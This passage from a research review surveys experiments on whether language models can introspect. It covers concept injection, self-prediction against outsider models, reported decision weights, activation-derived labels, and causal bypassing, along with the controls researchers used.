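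One fixed vector can't contain information about which trials have an injection, so the model must have drawn that information from its own activations. Macar and colleagues think the vector mainly makes Gemma more willing to report what it detects. The vector also helped with concepts injected in later layers than the vector itself, which suggests it strengthened existing mechanisms. They also describe work by Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and to name 71.2% of new concepts. This training made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests, another sign that refusal and reporting are connected.

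Rubin and colleagues cite later work by Hahami and colleagues, who found that training can also improve localisation. But a better score after training is weaker evidence of a general ability than the same score without it, because fine-tuning may give a model a mechanism that works only for the task. For this reason, Singh and colleagues tested only models without such training. Rubin and colleagues also cite Tang and colleagues, who found that a model can report an internal signal accurately by relying on something else that varies with it. Training on examples in which experimenters directly changed the signal reduced this problem.

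## Whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider can

Concept injection gives a model information that outsiders lack, but it creates a state that would not arise in ordinary use. Researchers can test whether a model has private information about its ordinary habits and states by asking the model and an outsider the same questions about the model and comparing their answers.

Nisbett and Wilson made this comparison with people in their 1977 work. According to an essay on the discussion site GreaterWrong, they asked outside observers to predict which word lists would change people's answers. The observers' guesses didn't correlate with the words' real effects but correlated strongly with the guesses of the people who had seen the words. Both groups seem to have relied on the same general ideas about what influences people.

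### Two models trained on the same record

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, turned this comparison into a test for language models. They trained model A to predict its own behaviour and model B to predict A's behaviour from the same examples. If A's predictions come only from patterns in those examples, an equally capable B should do about as well. If A does better, it may have information that the examples don't contain.

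The researchers ask the model hypothetical questions about its own responses, such as what the second character of its output would be if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". Other questions ask whether its next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the option that brings in more money. The model must answer without a reasoning trace. The researchers then give it the prompt in a separate conversation and check its prediction against its response.

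They trained each model on 30,000 examples from six datasets and tested it on six others. The kinds of question stayed the same, so a model might practise predicting the second character of its Wikipedia completions and then be tested on predicting the second character of its lists of animals. Before training, the models did little or no better than always giving the most common answer. The table shows the results after training for two models, each of which also served as the outsider for the other.

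| Model A | A's accuracy in predicting itself | B's accuracy in predicting A |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behavior better than the other model could, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. For GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, the advantage in self-prediction was under 1 percentage point.

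Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself, by training it on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training altered its answers to other prompts too, but included no questions about its own behaviour. Where the behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. If it had relied on a memorised description of its old habits, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

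The comparison between models is harder to interpret because the training prompts ask B what "you" would do, but the correct answers describe A. Binder and colleagues expect B to have learned this from so many examples. However, Guo, Ruis and colleagues found in *Introspective Coupling* that models trained to explain a similar model's predictions often gave explanations that fitted their own behaviour better than that model's. B might therefore do badly partly because its answers drift towards its own behaviour. If so, the gap between A and B would overstate how much information A has that an outsider can't learn, but the drift would also suggest that models draw on their own behaviour when they answer such questions.

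### Predicting an answer by producing it

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict itself by self-simulation. Given "Near the summits of Mount", it might arrive at "Fuji" in one layer and extract its second letter, "u", in a later one. Both steps could happen in a single forward pass, before the model writes anything.

The method failed on longer responses. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. This may be because one forward pass is enough to work out a word but not a whole review.

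Singh and colleagues point out that self-simulation would give a model privileged access without second-order computation. The model would find "Fuji" by completing the sentence as usual, then extract the second letter as it would from any other word. Neither step requires the model to represent "Fuji" as its own answer. Similarly, a person can predict the next line they would sing by starting the song in their head, without learning anything about how they remember it.

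The self-predictions meet the internality requirement because the model writes nothing before it answers, and the changed-behaviour experiment is evidence that they are grounded. However, the predictions are accurate only about half the time, and the experiments don't establish that they involve metacognitive representation.

A model's advantage over an outsider also disappeared on some questions about itself that it could answer well. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common answer. GPT-4o, trained on the same record of Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time, so Llama's predictions gave no sign of privileged access.

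Training for self-prediction also produced no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge. Newer training may generalise better. Researchers on the forum LessWrong trained models to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. The models also got better at predicting whether hints had influenced their answers, on datasets they had not trained on. But as the "Are you sure?" result shows, models can get better at predicting themselves by learning patterns that an outsider could learn too.

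### How similar the outsider should be

Two models may differ in their training data, size and design, so one might predict itself better than the other can because its predictions and its actual answers reflect the same training. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) addressed this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by comparing models with very similar ones, including versions that differed only in their random starting weights.

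They used pairs of sentences in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. Since a language model assigns a probability to any text, its preference between two sentences can be measured without asking it anything:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, or whether each sentence was acceptable, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer, which gave its stated preference. They compared each model's stated preferences with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model. If a model can introspect on its probabilities, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match a near-identical copy's.

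Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves. The correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within the same model. Similar models predicted each other somewhat better than dissimilar ones did, but a model had no advantage in predicting itself once the analysis accounted for similarity.

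The result was the same when the models chose between two words to continue a text. Some of these texts were nonsense or random sequences of words, which had no correct continuation that would make the models agree. This made it easier to detect whether a model could predict its own preferences rather than ones it shared with other models.

The models usually answered the grammar questions correctly, so they evidently understood them. But the questions were about English, and the prompts did not ask the models to predict their own probabilities. A model that judges a sentence by a grammatical rule has answered properly even if its probabilities favour the other sentence. The experiment is therefore good evidence against treating a model's grammar judgements as a readout of its probabilities, but weaker evidence that models can't report which sentence their probabilities favour when asked.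 The researchers acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better. *Me, Myself, and π* reports that leading models predict their own behaviour better than comparable models can predict it, and that they learn to do this without explicit training in introspection.

### How much computation the outsider may use

An outsider with enough access to a model could always match its self-reports, so a fair comparison also has to limit what the outsider can do. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) defines introspection as a process, which may be imperfect, that gives a system more reliable information about its internal states than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less.

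They illustrate the definition with an example in which someone takes a sleeping person's temperature. If the person wakes up, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever, the report is causally connected to their temperature, but anyone else could have read the same thermometer. The researchers argue that the sampling-temperature reports studied by Comșa and Shanahan are similar, because the model infers the setting from text that others can read.

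Researchers asked four GPT and Gemini models to write factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to judge whether their own temperature setting was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual setting was. In a second experiment, they were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and did no better than chance at either.

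The requirement about computing also creates a problem for the results of Binder and colleagues. An outsider who can run Llama can give it the sentence about the mountain and look at the second character of the reply. This takes about as much computing as asking Llama for a prediction and is far more accurate. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their tasks have no practical use. The advantage they found counts as privileged access only if the outsider has a record of the model's past behaviour but can't run the model.

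### Reporting randomly chosen preferences

Predicting an answer is also less informative than explaining it. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could report how much weight they gave different considerations when making a decision.

They invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was choosing a condo. Every choice involved five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The decision-maker chose the option with the higher total:

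score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here x₁ to x₅ are the option's values for the five attributes, adjusted to a common scale, and w₁ to w₅ are the weights. If Macbeth's weight for ceiling height was −80, he strongly preferred low ceilings.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing them the weights. They then gave the models new choices and estimated the learned weights from their answers. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report the weights without giving a decision. The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the estimated ones.

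| Reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before learning the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the models on the correct weights for half the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The same kind of training also improved the models' reports about 100 new decision-makers, for whom the models had to rely on preferences they already had. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

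The models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random, or worked them out by rereading their choices, which were in other conversations. But training on the choices may have taught the models a description of each decision-maker along with the behaviour. A model could then use that stored description to report that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, without monitoring the process that makes the choice. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models were introspecting.

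In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025), Morris and Plunkett discuss causal bypassing, in which an intervention produces both an internal state and an accurate report of it, but the report doesn't depend on the state. A stored description such as "I am risk-seeking" may be true in familiar situations but fail in new ones, where a report based on the current state could remain accurate. One way to tell the two apart would be to alter the weights during a decision without retraining the model, since only a report based on the current state should change as a result.

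The experiment also lacks the kind of outsider that Binder and colleagues used. The original models had not seen the decision-makers' choices, so their failure shows only that the information came from training. A different model trained on the same choices might report Macbeth's weights just as well. For the new decision-makers, common sense could also help, because the models' existing preferences probably resemble most people's. The reports are fairly accurate and meet the internality requirement, but the experiments don't establish grounding or privileged access.

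### Labels made from activations

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tried to test access to internal states more directly. They adapted neurofeedback, in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. In the monitoring version for language models, the feedback is a label computed from the model's activations.

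The researchers run the model on a sentence, average its activations at one layer across the tokens and measure how far the result points in a chosen direction:

score = direction · average activations

Ji-An and colleagues label each sentence 1 if its score is above a cutoff and 0 otherwise. They put many labeled sentences in a prompt, add a new sentence and ask the model for its label. The prompt doesn't explain what the labels mean. They reason that the model has to monitor the relevant activations to predict the label correctly.

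The sentences described moral and immoral actions. One direction came from a classifier trained to separate the two kinds of action. Others were principal components, the directions along which the activations varied most across the sentences. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy improved as the prompt included more examples. It was most accurate with the classifier's direction, and among the principal components it was more accurate with those that accounted for more of the variation. Its accuracy was still well below an ideal observer's. The researchers concluded that models can monitor a limited part of their activations.

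However, a label that comes from activations can still be easy to predict from the text. If most moral sentences are labeled 1 and most immoral ones 0, the model can learn to classify the sentences by morality, just as it would if a person had written the labels. Singh and colleagues, who also devised the three-option injection test, checked for this in two ways.

For the morality direction, the researchers shuffled the moral and immoral labels before training the classifier, which produced an arbitrary direction. The labels this direction assigned were still an exact function of the model's activations, so a model that could monitor those activations in general should have been able to predict them. But accuracy fell almost to the level reached by always choosing the more common label. The result was similar for Llama 3.1 70B and a Qwen model.

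For the principal components, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer processes them. They averaged the embeddings over each sentence, which discards word order. With the same number of examples, this classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. A component might largely reflect an obvious property such as sentence length.

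These controls don't prove that the models ignored their activations. A model could use its internal state even when the text would be enough, and an arbitrary direction may be unusually hard to monitor because it accounts for little of the variation. But the controls remove the reason to think that success required privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) makes the same objection to the other half of the study, in which models tried to control their activations.

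Without an intervention, the input text and the model's weights determine its activations. Anyone who can run the model can therefore recover them, so whether a label counts as "recoverable from the input" depends on how much computation the outsider may use. Singh and colleagues' result is convincing because their classifier was simple. The comparison would have shown much less if matching the model had required an equally large network.

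### When memory and the prompt disagree

A related study tested models on a more specific internal state. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models prompts that contradicted facts they had learned. A prompt might present evidence that the capital of France is Rome rather than Paris. They calculated how strongly each answer was represented across the model's layers, a measure they call belief dominance. They then sorted the values into three groups, showed the model 30 labelled examples and asked it to predict the group for new cases.

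Singh and colleagues trained a classifier that received only the input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". It had no information about the conflict because it received neither the question nor the false evidence. The table compares its accuracy with the models' reported accuracy.

| Model | Belief measured | Model's accuracy | Two-name classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Remembered answer | 46% | 50% |
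| Llama 3 70B | Answer in the prompt | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Remembered answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Answer in the prompt | 42% | 50% |

The classifier could learn from up to 450 examples, so it had an advantage over a model with 30 in its prompt. Still, its success shows that the names alone contain enough information for a classifier to match the models. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on how common the names are, since models tend to better remember facts about things that are mentioned often.

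Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a hidden state representing the false answer while keeping the text the same. The model then predicted a higher value for the false belief and a lower one for the remembered belief. This is stronger evidence than the original predictions because it shows that the report depends on something inside the network. But the injection may have changed which name the model was processing. A model that estimated belief strength from the names would then give a different answer, even without access to the strength of its beliefs. To rule this out, researchers would need to change the strength of a belief without changing the representations of the names.

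### Training reports to follow the right signal

Suppose researchers train a model to report the strength of an internal signal for danger. In ordinary text, the signal is strong when a sentence contains words such as "fire" and "explosion", so the model can learn to report accurately by looking for those words, without using the signal.

Researchers can break the connection between the signal and alarming words by strengthening the signal while the model reads a calm sentence and weakening it while the model reads an alarming one. If the training answers match the altered signal, a model that relies only on alarming words will report the signal incorrectly. Training then favours reports that depend on the signal itself.

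According to Rubin and colleagues, *Interventional training reduces causal bypass in in-context introspection*, by Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), found that training of this kind made reports less dependent on such cues. This matters for the studies that used labels derived from activations, because more training on ordinary sentences could improve a model's accuracy while reinforcing its reliance on the same cues.

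*Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) suggests that models can apply such training to new cases. After a model with 7 billion parameters learned to report injected concepts, it correctly named "volcano", which was not among the training concepts.

However, interventions can also create shortcuts. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), which describes a method for training small models to introspect, warns that causal bypassing can make introspective reports look accurate. In the danger example, strengthening the signal might also leave an unusual trace elsewhere in the activations, and the model could learn to report that trace instead. Testing the model on natural changes in the signal, or on interventions that leave different traces, would help show whether it had learned to use the signal or the trace.
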